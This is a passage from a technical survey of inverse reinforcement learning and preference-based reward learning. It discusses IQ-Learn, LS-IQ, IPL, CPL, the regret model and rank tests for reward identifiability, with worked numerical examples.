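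A correlation measured in one environment also does not show whether the reward would work in another. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards their method recovers depend on the environment's dynamics, so they do not transfer straightforwardly to new settings. A Q-value includes the consequences of the old transition probabilities. The operator removes them exactly only if Q is exact, and even then the χ² penalty favors some compatible rewards over others based on their size on the expert's steps. The recovered reward is therefore not enough to predict what the cyclist would do after the city retimes its traffic lights. As a possible next step, Garg and colleagues suggest training an explicit reward model on the learned Q-function.

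Zeng and colleagues use an explicit reward network from the start. Their algorithm alternates between one policy update and one reward update. The reward update raises the reward along an expert trajectory and lowers it along a trajectory from the current policy. They report better results than existing methods when an agent trains on the recovered reward in a changed environment. For this kind of transfer, they recommend a reward that depends only on the state. That restriction probably matters more than the likelihood objective, since rewards that produce the same policy also have the same likelihood.

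### Penalties on both sides, and episodes that end

Garg and colleagues derived the χ² penalty for the expert's steps, but in continuous control their code also applied it to the agent's steps, because this made training more stable. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what that version does. It minimises the χ² divergence between the expert's distribution and an equal mixture of the expert's and the agent's, and its best reward is

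r(s,a) = (1/c) (ρ_E − ρ_π) / (ρ_E + ρ_π),

where c is the strength of the penalty. This always lies between −1/c and 1/c. If the agent takes some action 100 times as often as the expert, the original formula gives −198α, while the new one gives about −0.98/c. Since Q sums rewards over many steps, the limit on the reward also limits Q.

Completing the square in the objective shows that the method fits the implicit reward to a target of 1/c on the expert's steps and −1/c on the agent's, which is close to what SQIL does. The target depends only on who took the step, so any information in the reward about the task must come from how often the expert and the agent each end up in the same situations.

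Al-Hafez and colleagues also found an error in how IQ-Learn treats absorbing states, the states in which an episode ends. Its code gives them a value of zero. If the reward is −1 per step and γ is 0.99, carrying on forever has a value of −100, so an agent gains by crashing early. If rewards are positive, it gains by staying alive without doing the task. LS-IQ instead gives an absorbing state the value of receiving its target reward forever, which in this example is −100 when the agent crashes. In a toy task where a point must reach a goal while avoiding a region that ends the episode, IQ-Learn's operator did not reach the goal consistently and the corrected one succeeded. One variant of IQ-Learn also did poorly on the simulated Atlas, Walker and Hopper robots, where falls end episodes, and they suspect the same cause.

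The policy update is also inconsistent. Once the penalty covers the agent's steps, it depends on the policy, so the softmax of Q no longer solves the inner problem exactly. LS-IQ can correct this with an additional critic, but the correction made little difference in the experiments. Setting the target for Q on every expert step to the highest possible value, 1/(c(1 − γ)), is cruder but helped much more. Al-Hafez and colleagues say they can justify this change only intuitively. If Q reaches that target at every expert step, the operator returns the same reward, 1/c, for all of them, so the recovered reward doesn't show which steps mattered. With this target and the other changes, LS-IQ matched or beat the methods it was compared with, using between 1 and 25 demonstrations.

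Later work has mostly built on these methods for control. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ to train a drone to fly fast by vision, a task in which episodes often end in a collision or at the goal. *UNIQ* (2024) learns offline from demonstrations of what to avoid. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) combines good and bad demonstrations in an objective that includes IQ-Learn's as a special case.

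### Guarantees for offline data

Garg and colleagues proved that their problem has a unique solution, but not how much data an offline learner needs to get close to it. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, give such a result for a related algorithm called SPOIL. They start from a known identity. The gap in average reward between the expert and a policy π equals

E_ρE[ Q^π(s,a) − Q^π(s,π) ],

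where Q^π is the policy's true Q-function without entropy and Q^π(s,π) is its average over the actions of π. The learner does not know Q^π. However, if this expression is small for every candidate Q-function, it is also small for the right one.

Without entropy and the regulariser, IQ-Learn has the same objective as SPOIL but optimises it in a different order. IQ-Learn solves for the policy at each Q and then maximises over Q. Moulin and colleagues argue that the resulting function can be "highly nonsmooth", and they see no clear way to bound the performance of the resulting policy. SPOIL finds the Q-function under which the current policy compares worst with the expert, shifts the policy slightly towards actions to which that Q-function assigns high values, and repeats.

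If the Q-function of every policy is a linear combination of d known features, SPOIL comes within ε of the expert's average reward with a number of samples proportional to d/((1 − γ)²ε²), up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε thus takes about four times as much data. For general function classes, the number of samples grows as ε⁻⁴, so halving ε takes about sixteen times as much. Earlier offline guarantees typically assumed that the expert's policy belongs to a known class. SPOIL doesn't, which is attractive for human data, but its assumption about Q-functions is strong. On three standard control tasks, it performed about as well as IQ-Learn.

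This guarantee covers the policy's performance but not the accuracy of a reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error in a reward by doing in two steps what IQ-Learn's χ² objective does in one. The first step estimates the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood. The second uses least squares to select one reward from all those compatible with that policy, giving more weight to states that the expert visits often. The bounds show how the reward error depends on the amount of data, the temperature and the complexity of the policy class, and they hold even though successive steps of a demonstration are not independent. The error is the distance to the reward that least squares would select if the expert's policy were known exactly. Belomestny and colleagues describe that reward as a canonical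 representative of the compatible ones, so the expert's actual reward may be a different one.

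## How are rewards recovered from preference comparisons?

Comparisons, like demonstrations, can train a Q-function directly. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), the method of Hejna and Sadigh, keeps the Bradley–Terry model but replaces the reward of each step with the implicit reward. The log-odds of preferring σ₁ to σ₂ become

Σ over σ₁ of ( Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] ) − Σ over σ₂ of ( Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] ).

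The loss is the same as before, but its gradient now adjusts a Q-function, so there is no reward model to train.

### Fitting Q and V in turn

The V in this formula should be the soft value of Q, which changes whenever Q changes. IPL therefore alternates between two updates: it fits Q to the comparisons while holding V fixed, then moves V towards the soft value of the new Q. In the KL-regularised version, the V update minimises the average of e^z − z − 1 over recorded actions, where z = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β. Setting the derivative with respect to V(s) to zero gives E[e^z] = 1, so V(s) = β log E[exp(Q(s,a)/β)], with a drawn from μ. This update gives the usual log-sum-exp without listing the actions or estimating Q-values for actions outside the dataset. It can also use unlabelled recordings. Finally, IPL trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each one by e^z.

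Hejna and Sadigh used the V update from implicit Q-learning (IQL) in most of their experiments because earlier work on the same benchmarks used IQL. IQL fits V by squared error, with a weight of 0.7 where Q is above V and 0.3 where it is below, which places V somewhat above the average Q. The same Q-function would therefore imply a different reward with this V than with the log-sum-exp V.

### The constant-shift problem

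Adding a constant c to every reward does not change a comparison between two segments of k steps, because both sums rise by kc. But it raises Q everywhere by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), or 100c when γ is 0.99. The labels therefore don't determine the overall level of Q. Many reinforcement learning algorithms raise Q until it reaches a maximum, but here there may be no maximum, since the implicit rewards can keep rising without increasing the loss.

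IPL deals with this by adding a penalty of λ times the average squared implicit reward over the recorded steps. If the data consist of one comparison between two single steps and λ is 0.5, the best rewards are 0.52 for the preferred step and −0.52 for the other (a calculation not in the paper), which gives the person's answer a probability of 74 per cent. Without the penalty, any constant could be added to both rewards without changing this probability, and the gap between them would grow without limit.

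Removing the penalty greatly lowered scores in the experiments. The score fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on one dataset for Hopper, the one-legged robot, and from 57.6 to 13.8 on a task in which a robot arm moves a can. Moderate changes to λ made little difference in many cases.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hejna and Sadigh prove in their Theorem 1 that IPL converges to the optimal policy for r*, the reward that minimises the regularised loss. They assume that the algorithm that updates V or the policy converges to the optimal policy for a fixed reward, and that the regularised loss is strictly convex in the reward.

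The proof applies to tabular Q-functions. Because the loss is strictly convex in the reward, only one reward, r*, minimises it. For a fixed policy the inverse operator is one-to-one, so searching over Q-functions is equivalent to searching over rewards. Each full round of fitting must therefore end at the Q-function whose implicit reward is r*. When the policy improves, the next round recovers r* again, but with the Q-function of the better policy, so the policy improves under a fixed reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If the squared penalty covers every state and action, it makes the loss strictly convex by turning the problem into logistic regression with an L2 penalty.

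In practice, a neural network replaces the table, each round takes a small step instead of fitting Q completely, and the penalty applies only to recorded steps. Even in the ideal case, r* is the reward that best balances the labels against the penalty, which may differ from the person's own reward. A separate reward model with the same penalty would lead to the same policy, so the theorem gives no reason to expect better behaviour from IPL, and any argument for using it has to be practical.

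### How well it works

Kim and colleagues collected the human labels that Hejna and Sadigh used. Each dataset has 100 or 500 comparisons, and the segments are 50 or 100 steps long. Kim and colleagues also built the Preference Transformer, a large reward model that uses the history of a segment. The simpler "Markovian" reward model scores each step from its state and action alone. All the methods in the table use IQL, and the scores are averages over five runs.

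| Dataset | True reward | Markovian reward model | Preference Transformer | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 83.1 | 70.2 | 84.5 | 73.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 73.6 | 103.0 | 69.0 | 74.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 73.1 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 59.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 107.8 | 109.1 | 110.1 | 108.5 |
| Lift, proficient operators | 96.8 | 98.8 | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Lift, mixed operators | 86.8 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
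| Can, proficient operators | 74.5 | 76.4 | 69.7 | 74.8 |
| Can, mixed operators | 56.3 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 57.6 |

Hejna and Sadigh count IPL as equal to or better than the Markovian reward model on six of the eight datasets, treating scores within 5 per cent as equal. But IPL's average score is 79.2, the same as the Preference Transformer's and lower than the Markovian model's 83.7. IPL's results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2 for the Markovian model. Careful tuning seems to matter more than the choice between explicit and implicit rewards, since Kim and colleagues' version of the Markovian model scored 11.6 on the first dataset, while Hejna and Sadigh's scored 70.2.

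IPL has 278,537 parameters, only about 20 per cent fewer than the Markovian reward-model system's 348,426. The Preference Transformer has 2,942,218. When Hejna and Sadigh cut IPL and the Markovian system to about 14,000 parameters each, IPL succeeded in at least 90 per cent of attempts at opening a drawer, and the Markovian system in fewer than 20 per cent. But on a button-pressing task, the Markovian system did better at every amount of data. IPL also has fewer settings to tune, because nobody has to decide when to stop training a reward model.

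IPL does worse when there are few labels. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. With 100 labels, the Markovian reward model did better than IPL on seven of the tasks, sometimes by a wide margin, such as 98 per cent against 29 per cent on pulling a lever. With 200 labels, each method did better on four.

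Hejna and Sadigh say a likely source of trouble in IPL, and a core limitation, is that the implicit reward and the policy both keep changing during training, which sometimes makes learning less stable. A two-stage system fixes the reward before the policy starts to learn from it. In IPL, each update to V changes the implicit reward even if Q stays the same, and Q then has to fit the comparisons again.

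As with imitation, an agent's high score is weak evidence that the learned reward is correct. Gao and colleagues avoided D4RL, the collection that contains the Hopper and Walker datasets, because earlier work had shown that agents can score highly on it even with incorrect rewards. In the table, the agent trained on the true reward scored lower on Hopper's medium-expert data than one trained on a learned reward.

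### Do people judge by reward or by regret?

So far we have assumed that the person adds up the rewards in each clip. Suppose a robot earns a reward only on reaching a goal, and it doesn't reach the goal in either of two clips. Both sums are zero, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the person is equally likely to prefer either clip. But if the robot is walking towards the goal in one clip and away from it in the other, most people would prefer the first.

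The regret model, which Knox and colleagues proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), gives the sensible answer here. It keeps the logistic formula but replaces each step's reward with the optimal advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how an action compares with the best action in that state. Regret is the negative sum of these advantages.

The two models can predict opposite preferences for the same person. On the cyclist's ride, someone who sums rewards prefers the first stretch of the main road to the canal's flight of steps 97 per cent of the time. Someone who judges by regret compares advantages, which are the Q-values minus the soft value of 8.81. The advantage is −1.31 for the main road and −0.31 for the steps, which lead to a better ride, so this person prefers the steps 73 per cent of the time.

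If labels come from regret and the analyst assumes summed rewards, the quantity that fits the labels is the advantage. Applied to soft Q-functions, this means that IPL, with unlimited data and no penalty, would return A as the implicit reward (if it also got the constant right). The Q-function would be A as well, since the soft value of A is zero in every state. The advantage is related to the true reward by

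A(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

This is a case of potential shaping, which adds γ times some function of the next state to the reward and subtracts the same function of the current state. Here the function is V. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, proved that the exact advantage has the same optimal policies as the true reward, which may explain why methods that assume summed rewards work so well. In their tests, an ordinary Q-learning agent needed less experience when its reward was the advantage than when it was the true reward, because under the advantage the best action in each state already has the highest immediate reward.

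So the mistake does little harm to someone who only wants a good policy for the same environment, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants the reward, because the recovered function contains V, and V depends on the old traffic. If the jams disappear, an agent with the advantage as its reward still mostly takes the canal, while the actual cyclist would switch to the main road.

Errors in the constant can also harm the policy. An exact advantage (in the version without entropy) has a maximum of zero in every state, but comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine that maximum. In a task without discounting, if the learned function has a positive sum around some loop of states, an agent that uses it as a reward maximizes its total by repeating that loop forever. If every loop has a negative sum, the agent does so by ending the episode, even where it should continue. Knox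 and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds, comparing an agent that treated the learned advantage as a reward with one that took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the loop sums correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Including zero-reward steps after the end of an episode in the compared segments moved the maxima closer to zero, though not all the way.

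IPL's penalty fixes the constant differently, by pulling the implicit rewards towards zero on average. If the labels reflect regret, this would leave the best actions with rewards above zero and could give an agent a reason to delay finishing the task, although discounting weakens the effect.

Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicts human comparisons better than the summed-reward model, and that the rewards learned with it lead to policies more in line with people's preferences. This is evidence against summed reward, but the regret model makes the demanding assumption that the judge knows roughly how well the best possible behaviour would have done. Knox and colleagues accept that the model does not describe everyone. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds that summed reward remains appealing because learning a reward with it is simpler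 and much existing research builds on it.

### Learning the policy directly

For someone who accepts the regret model and only wants a policy, there is a shorter route. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), start from the fact that with entropy the optimal advantage is β log π(a|s). They put this into the regret model, so that the log-odds of preferring σ₁ to σ₂ are

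β Σ over σ₁ of γᵗ log π(a|s) − β Σ over σ₂ of γᵗ log π(a|s).

Training adjusts π until these odds match the labels. It needs no reward model, Q-function or record of next states. The constant-shift problem also disappears, because adding a constant to every log-probability in a state would stop the action probabilities from summing to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy given unlimited comparisons from a person who follows the regret model. CPL reduces to DPO, a method for training language models, when both segments are single steps from the same state. The one-step version of IPL also reduces to DPO.

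CPL still implies a reward, β log π(a|s), for which the learned policy π is always optimal. Demonstrations alone can provide this reward, so under the regret model, comparisons do not identify the true reward any better than demonstrations do.

With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues discourage those policies by giving the rejected segment less weight in the loss, so that a policy lowers its loss by giving recorded actions high probability. They tested the method on six Meta-World tasks, with labels computed from the advantages of a fully trained agent. With one comparison per segment and numerical descriptions of the state, CPL beat a reward model followed by IQL on five of the six tasks. When the policy used images, the two did about equally well on most tasks. CPL used 2.1 million parameters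 and trained in 10.2 hours, while the reward model with IQL used 9.6 million and took 16.5 hours.

These results are better evidence about the algorithms than about people. CPL's Meta-World labels came from advantages, while Hejna and Sadigh had labelled their Meta-World segments by summing the true reward, so each method was tested on labels that matched its own assumptions. The results on human labels from Kim and colleagues are also inconclusive. CPL scored 109.1 on Hopper's medium-expert data, against 88.6 for the reward model with IQL, but 48.3 against 71.6 on Walker's medium-replay data. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the Walker labels do not follow the regret model, because they learned from Kim and colleagues that a single user had produced them with a pre-planned set of rules.

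*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL and gives the same two reasons for avoiding a reward model: people may not judge by summed reward, and the reinforcement learning stage is computationally difficult.

### Adding demonstrations

If people do sum rewards, demonstrations and comparisons measure different things, so together they can reveal more than either alone. The cyclist's choices show that the Q-value of the main road is 1 lower than that of the canal. Comparisons of the first stretches show that the main road's immediate reward is 3.5 higher. Subtracting 3.5 from −1 leaves −4.5, which must be the discounted value of what follows the main road minus that of what follows the canal. This matches the original numbers, since 0.9 × (5 − 10) = −4.5. If the person judges by regret, the comparisons only give the same −1 as the choices.

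In principle one Q-function could fit both kinds of data, with Q − V explaining the demonstrations and Q − γE[V(s′)] the comparisons. Existing methods mostly keep an explicit reward. Ibarz and colleagues first cloned the demonstrations in 2018 and then refined the policy with comparisons, which worked substantially better than using either alone. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, do both at once. They look for a reward that maximises

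w × (log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions) + (log-likelihood of the comparison labels),

where the first likelihood uses the best KL-regularised policy for that same reward, and w sets how much the demonstrations count. With w = 0 the reward depends only on the comparisons, and the method becomes the usual two-stage one. Li and colleagues report large gains over existing methods on language models and simulated robots, especially when one kind of data is scarce or poor. They also note that earlier researchers found methods without a reward model, IPL among them, unstable in training.

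Gao and colleagues use demonstrations to work out which moments in a segment the person approved of. A label applies to the whole segment, and they found that the rewards a standard model learned were almost the same from one step to the next. Their method finds the closest expert step for every step in a segment and gives more weight to the steps with the closest matches. The weights sum to 1 over the segment, and a weighted sum of rewards replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry model. With one demonstration and 100 labels, the success rate at closing a box was 46.8 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for the Markovian reward model. The method was not the best on every task, and its assumption that the steps most like the expert's matter most is debatable. The moment when a robot drops the box may be what the person objected to, but it gets little weight because it looks nothing like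 the expert's behaviour.

### Fewer questions

Labeling preferences takes human effort, so some recent work tries to choose more informative comparisons. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) train several reward models on resampled labels and a value function for each. They then ask for a preference between the two recorded trajectories for which two of the value functions disagree most about the difference in value. This focuses the comparisons on disagreements that could change the policy, whereas older methods often tried to make the reward accurate everywhere. Yang and colleagues report strong results on Meta-World with as few as ten comparisons.

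OPRIDE keeps a separate reward model so that its second stage can use established offline algorithms. That stage also lowers γ at the steps where the Q estimates vary most, which limits how far an overestimated reward can spread to earlier states. Doing this in IPL would be awkward because γ is part of the formula for the implicit reward, so lowering it at some steps would change the reward that training fits to the comparisons.

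## Which rewards fit the data equally well, and what narrows them down?

Imagine an observer with unlimited demonstrations from one environment. She knows exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, and she also knows the transition probabilities, γ and β. Cao and colleagues proved which rewards she still cannot rule out. Take a policy π that gives every action some probability, and choose any function v of the state. Exactly one reward then has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value:

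r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

The inverse soft Bellman operator gives a short proof of the formula. Let Q(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s). The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the soft value of this Q is v(s), and its softmax is π. Applying the operator to Q gives the formula. Conversely, every reward that has π as its soft-optimal policy fits the formula, with v equal to that reward's soft value. The demonstrations therefore determine the β log π(a|s) term, but v can be any function of the state.

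These rewards make up the feasible reward set. With n states and k actions, a reward is a list of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free numbers in the reward, one for each state. If the observer didn't know β, the reward's scale would also be undetermined, since doubling both the reward and β gives the same policy.

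Many maximum-entropy methods treat an action's probability as proportional to the exponential of its reward. Cao and colleagues point out that this in effect takes v to be constant. It implicitly assumes that the demonstrator ignores the future.

### Two rewards for the same behaviour

In the two-state example, the agent moves from A with probability 3/4 and from B with probability 1/2. Adding 1 to both Q-values at A raises V(A) by 1 and gives a second reward function.

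| State and action | Original reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.693 | −0.193 |
| A, move | 0.752 | 1.752 |
| B, stay | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| B, move | −0.693 | −1.193 |

Both rewards give the same policy. But if the environment changes so that "move" from A leads back to A, both actions at A have the same future, and the agent chooses by immediate reward alone. Moving earns 1.445 more than staying under the original reward and 1.945 more under the shifted one, so the agent moves with probability 0.81 under the first and 0.87 under the second.

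The two rewards differ by the potential shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(A) = −1 and Φ(B) = 0. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every Markov decision process, but their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The two predictions differ because the table lists one number per state and action, so the shifted reward for moving from A still includes the shaping term for arriving at B. Recalculating the term for the new destination would lower the reward for moving from 1.752 to 1.252 and return the prediction to 0.81.

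Prediction in a new environment is even harder when the reward depends on the next state. Even a known Q-function determines only the average of the main road's rewards on clear and jammed days, but once the jams disappear, only the clear-day reward matters. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves more generally that, for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, a reward with the same Q-function as the true one can have any average value in the new environment. The result does not apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action, though the two-state example shows that those can also fail to transfer.

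Even more rewards fit the data when the demonstrator always takes the best action. A constant reward then explains any behaviour, since it makes every action optimal. Potential shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity in rewards of the form r(s,a) when the policy is soft, but when it is strictly optimal, one can also lower the rewards of the rejected actions by any amount without changing the fit.

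### What comparisons can determine

In principle, comparisons can narrow down the reward much further than demonstrations, depending on what the person compares and how they make mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour by its discounted sum of rewards. Its theorems cover unlimited comparisons between segments of any length starting anywhere, and between full trajectories that begin in one of the environment's starting states and never end. Noisy choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known noise level, while noiseless choices always favour the higher sum. The table shows what each kind of data leaves undetermined.

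| Compared items | Noisy choices | Noiseless choices |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | Only the rewards of impossible transitions | Those rewards and the scale; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| Full trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions | All of that and the scale, and possibly more |

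Noisy comparisons of segments determine every reward that matters, including its zero point, because the theorem allows a single step to be compared with an empty segment, whose rewards sum to zero. The log-odds of that choice give the step's reward directly. Real studies compare clips of equal length, so at least a constant added to every step's reward remains undetermined. The theorem also assumes that the person judges segments by summed reward, not by regret.

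One-step comparisons at A are enough to distinguish the two rewards in the example. A person with the original reward prefers moving to staying 81 per cent of the time, and a person with the shifted reward does so 87 per cent of the time. These figures match those in the changed environment, because an agent whose actions all lead to the same future chooses between them with the same probabilities as a Bradley–Terry judge with the same noise level.

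Comparisons of full trajectories that all start at A cannot distinguish the shifted reward from the original. Over an infinite trajectory, the discounted shaping terms cancel except for −Φ(A), so the shifted reward adds exactly 1 to every sum. Trajectories that start at B would keep the same sums, so comparing them with trajectories from A would reveal the shift.

Noisy choices are more informative than noiseless ones. A person who never makes mistakes prefers moving to staying every time under both rewards, so their choices don't show how much better moving is. If they make Bradley–Terry mistakes, the frequency of those mistakes reveals the size of the difference. As the paper acknowledges, this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If real people's mistakes follow another curve, the analyst will still calculate a size, but it will be wrong.

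Knowing only the order of the rewards may not be enough to find a good policy, even in the same environment. Suppose the cyclist ranks a clear main road above the canal and the canal above a jammed main road. Whether the main road is worth the risk depends on how much better or worse than the canal it can be, which a ranking of sure outcomes may not show. One remedy is to ask people to compare gambles, such as an even chance of a clear or a jammed road against the canal for certain. Unlimited noiseless comparisons of gambles over full trajectories determine the reward except for its scale, potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions. None of these affects the agent's optimal behaviour in that environment.

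### When the judge doesn't discount

The usual training loss for comparisons adds up rewards without discounting, while the agent that uses the reward has a γ below 1. This mismatch can make an otherwise harmless ambiguity harmful. (The derivation and example here are not from the papers.)

Add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step. Over an episode from s₀ to s_T, the sum changes by

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

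If all the compared episodes start in the same state and end in the same state, every sum changes by the same amount and every preference probability stays the same, whichever states the episodes visit in between. Φ therefore cannot be inferred from the comparisons.

For an agent with discount factor γ, the added term is the same as

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracketed term is potential shaping, which doesn't affect the optimal policy, but the remaining term gives the agent a bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) each time it arrives in s′, which can change its behavior.

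Suppose the cyclist has two other routes home, each with two stretches. The park route has rewards of 1 and then 0, and the hill route has 0 and then 1. Both sum to 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split between them. With γ = 0.9, the park route has a discounted value of 1 and the hill route 0.9, so the park is the best choice. Now let Φ be 2 at the top of the hill and zero everywhere else. The rewards on the hill route become 2 and −1. They still sum to 1, so the predicted preferences don't change, but the route's discounted value is now 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, which makes the hill the best choice.

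| Route | Rewards | Plain sum | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hill, original reward | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hill, with Φ added | 2, −1 | 1 | 1.1 |

A γ closer to 1 makes the bonus smaller for a given Φ, but the comparisons don't limit the size of Φ. Comparing clips that start and stop in different places works better. Here, a single comparison of the first stretches would reveal the change, because the original reward is higher by 1 for the park and the altered reward is higher by 1 for the hill. Christiano and colleagues used short clips, which have this advantage over whole episodes.

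### A second environment or a second discount factor

Changing the future while keeping the reward fixed can separate the immediate reward from the value of what follows. Suppose we observe two people with the same reward, or one person at two times, in environments with different transition probabilities or with different discount factors. Write P₁ and P₂ for averaging over the next state in each case. The formula from the start of the section applies to both:

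β log π₁ + v₁ − γ₁P₁v₁ = β log π₂ + v₂ − γ₂P₂v₂.

Only v₁ and v₂ are unknown here, so this is a system of linear equations in 2n unknowns, with one equation for every state and action. Cao and colleagues proved that if the two settings differ enough, either no reward fits both people or the reward is unique up to a constant. Finding that no reward fits can show that the two people don't share one. Behaviour can't determine the constant, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes what anyone does in these continuing problems.

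*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns "differ enough" into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, the test places the matrices I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side, where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ contain the transition probabilities for that action. It then stacks the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. There are 2n unknowns, and the required rank is one less because the constant remains undetermined.

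For the two-state example, let the first setting be the original environment, and let "move" from A lead back to A in the second. Both settings use γ = 0.5. The stacked matrix (a calculation not in the paper) is as follows.

| State and action | v₁(A) | v₁(B) | v₂(A) | v₂(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, move | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, move | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

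The bottom row is twice the "B, stay" row minus the "A, stay" row, so it does not raise the rank. The other three rows are independent, which gives the rank of 3 that the test requires. The second environment helps because it determines v₁(A) − v₁(B). Any reward compatible with the original behaviour has a gap of ln 3 + 0.5(v₁(A) − v₁(B)) between moving and staying at A. In the changed environment, that gap equals the log-odds of moving. If the agent there moves 81 per cent of the time, v₁(A) − v₁(B) must be 0.693, and only the constant remains undetermined.

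The test is simpler when both people are in the same environment and differ only in γ. We subtract the transition matrix of each remaining action from that of the first and stack the differences, and the resulting matrix must have rank n − 1. The two-state example also passes this test. For a more patient agent with γ = 0.9, the original reward predicts a 71 per cent chance of moving from A, and the shifted reward predicts 63 per cent.

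The test assumes unlimited data, so a narrow pass may be of little use in practice. If the second agent has a γ of 0.51 instead of 0.9, the predictions are 74.9 and 74.7 per cent, and it would take hundreds of thousands of recorded choices at A to tell them apart. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can also make a matrix that should fail the test pass it. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. A measure of how far the estimated matrix is from failing must exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each transition matrix and k is the number of actions. Halving ε takes about four times as many observed transitions.

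Rolland and colleagues checked the test on simulated agents. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the matrix always had the required rank of 35. On a grid with 100 squares, they compared two agents whose moves were replaced by a random step 20 and 40 per cent of the time, respectively. The recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant, and it also did so when only the discount factor varied. But these agents followed their soft policies exactly, and Rolland and colleagues note that people do not follow this idealised model.

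### Things the agent cannot influence

Some rewards remain ambiguous however many people we observe. Suppose the cyclist's state includes the weather, which changes independently of the rest of the state and of what the cyclist does. Adding or subtracting 5 from every reward on rainy days doesn't affect the choice of route, because the weather is the same whichever route the cyclist takes. Rolland and colleagues proved that when the state includes any such exogenous variable, the reward can't be identified, even up to a constant, from any number of demonstrators. These variables are common in economics, where a firm may respond to market shocks that it can't influence.

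Predicting behaviour in a new environment doesn't always require the full reward. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for when it doesn't. Roughly, if demonstrations in the new environment would add no information about the reward, then every reward that fits the existing data leads to the optimal policy there. They tried the test on a grid where wind pushes the agent. The reward was never identifiable, but after demonstrations under four different wind distributions, a fifth added no information. A reward fitted to those four produced the optimal policy under a new distribution. They conjecture that the number of distributions needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow in.

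A model of a company's investment decisions gave a similar result. Its 400 states combine a level of capital with a productivity shock that the company can't control. The matrix for two companies had rank 552, but identification requires 799. Even so, the second test showed that data from companies facing small shocks (standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04) would predict behaviour under much larger ones (0.6).

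In the same model, the analyst can also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. Only the three weights are then unknown. The corresponding test requires a rank of 803, which the model reaches, so the two companies' behaviour determines the reward exactly. Even the constant is fixed, because no weighted sum of these quantities is constant across all states and actions. This result depends on choosing the right quantities. If the companies also cared about something else, the method would either find no fit or attribute the effect to the wrong quantities.

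### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another common restriction is that the reward depends on where the agent is but not on what it does there. A single demonstrator may then be enough. In any state, the formula must give the same reward for every action, which requires

β log π(a|s) − γ E[v(s′) | s,a]

to be the same for all a. These conditions link v directly to the observed probabilities.

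In the two-state example, the conditions contradict each other. At A, staying and moving can have the same reward only if v(A) is 2.197 lower than v(B). At B, where the agent is indifferent, the two values must be equal. No state-only reward explains this behaviour, so the data can refute the assumption. If the agent instead moved from B only a quarter of the time, both conditions could hold. The reward per step would then be 2.197 higher at B than at A, and only the constant would remain undetermined.

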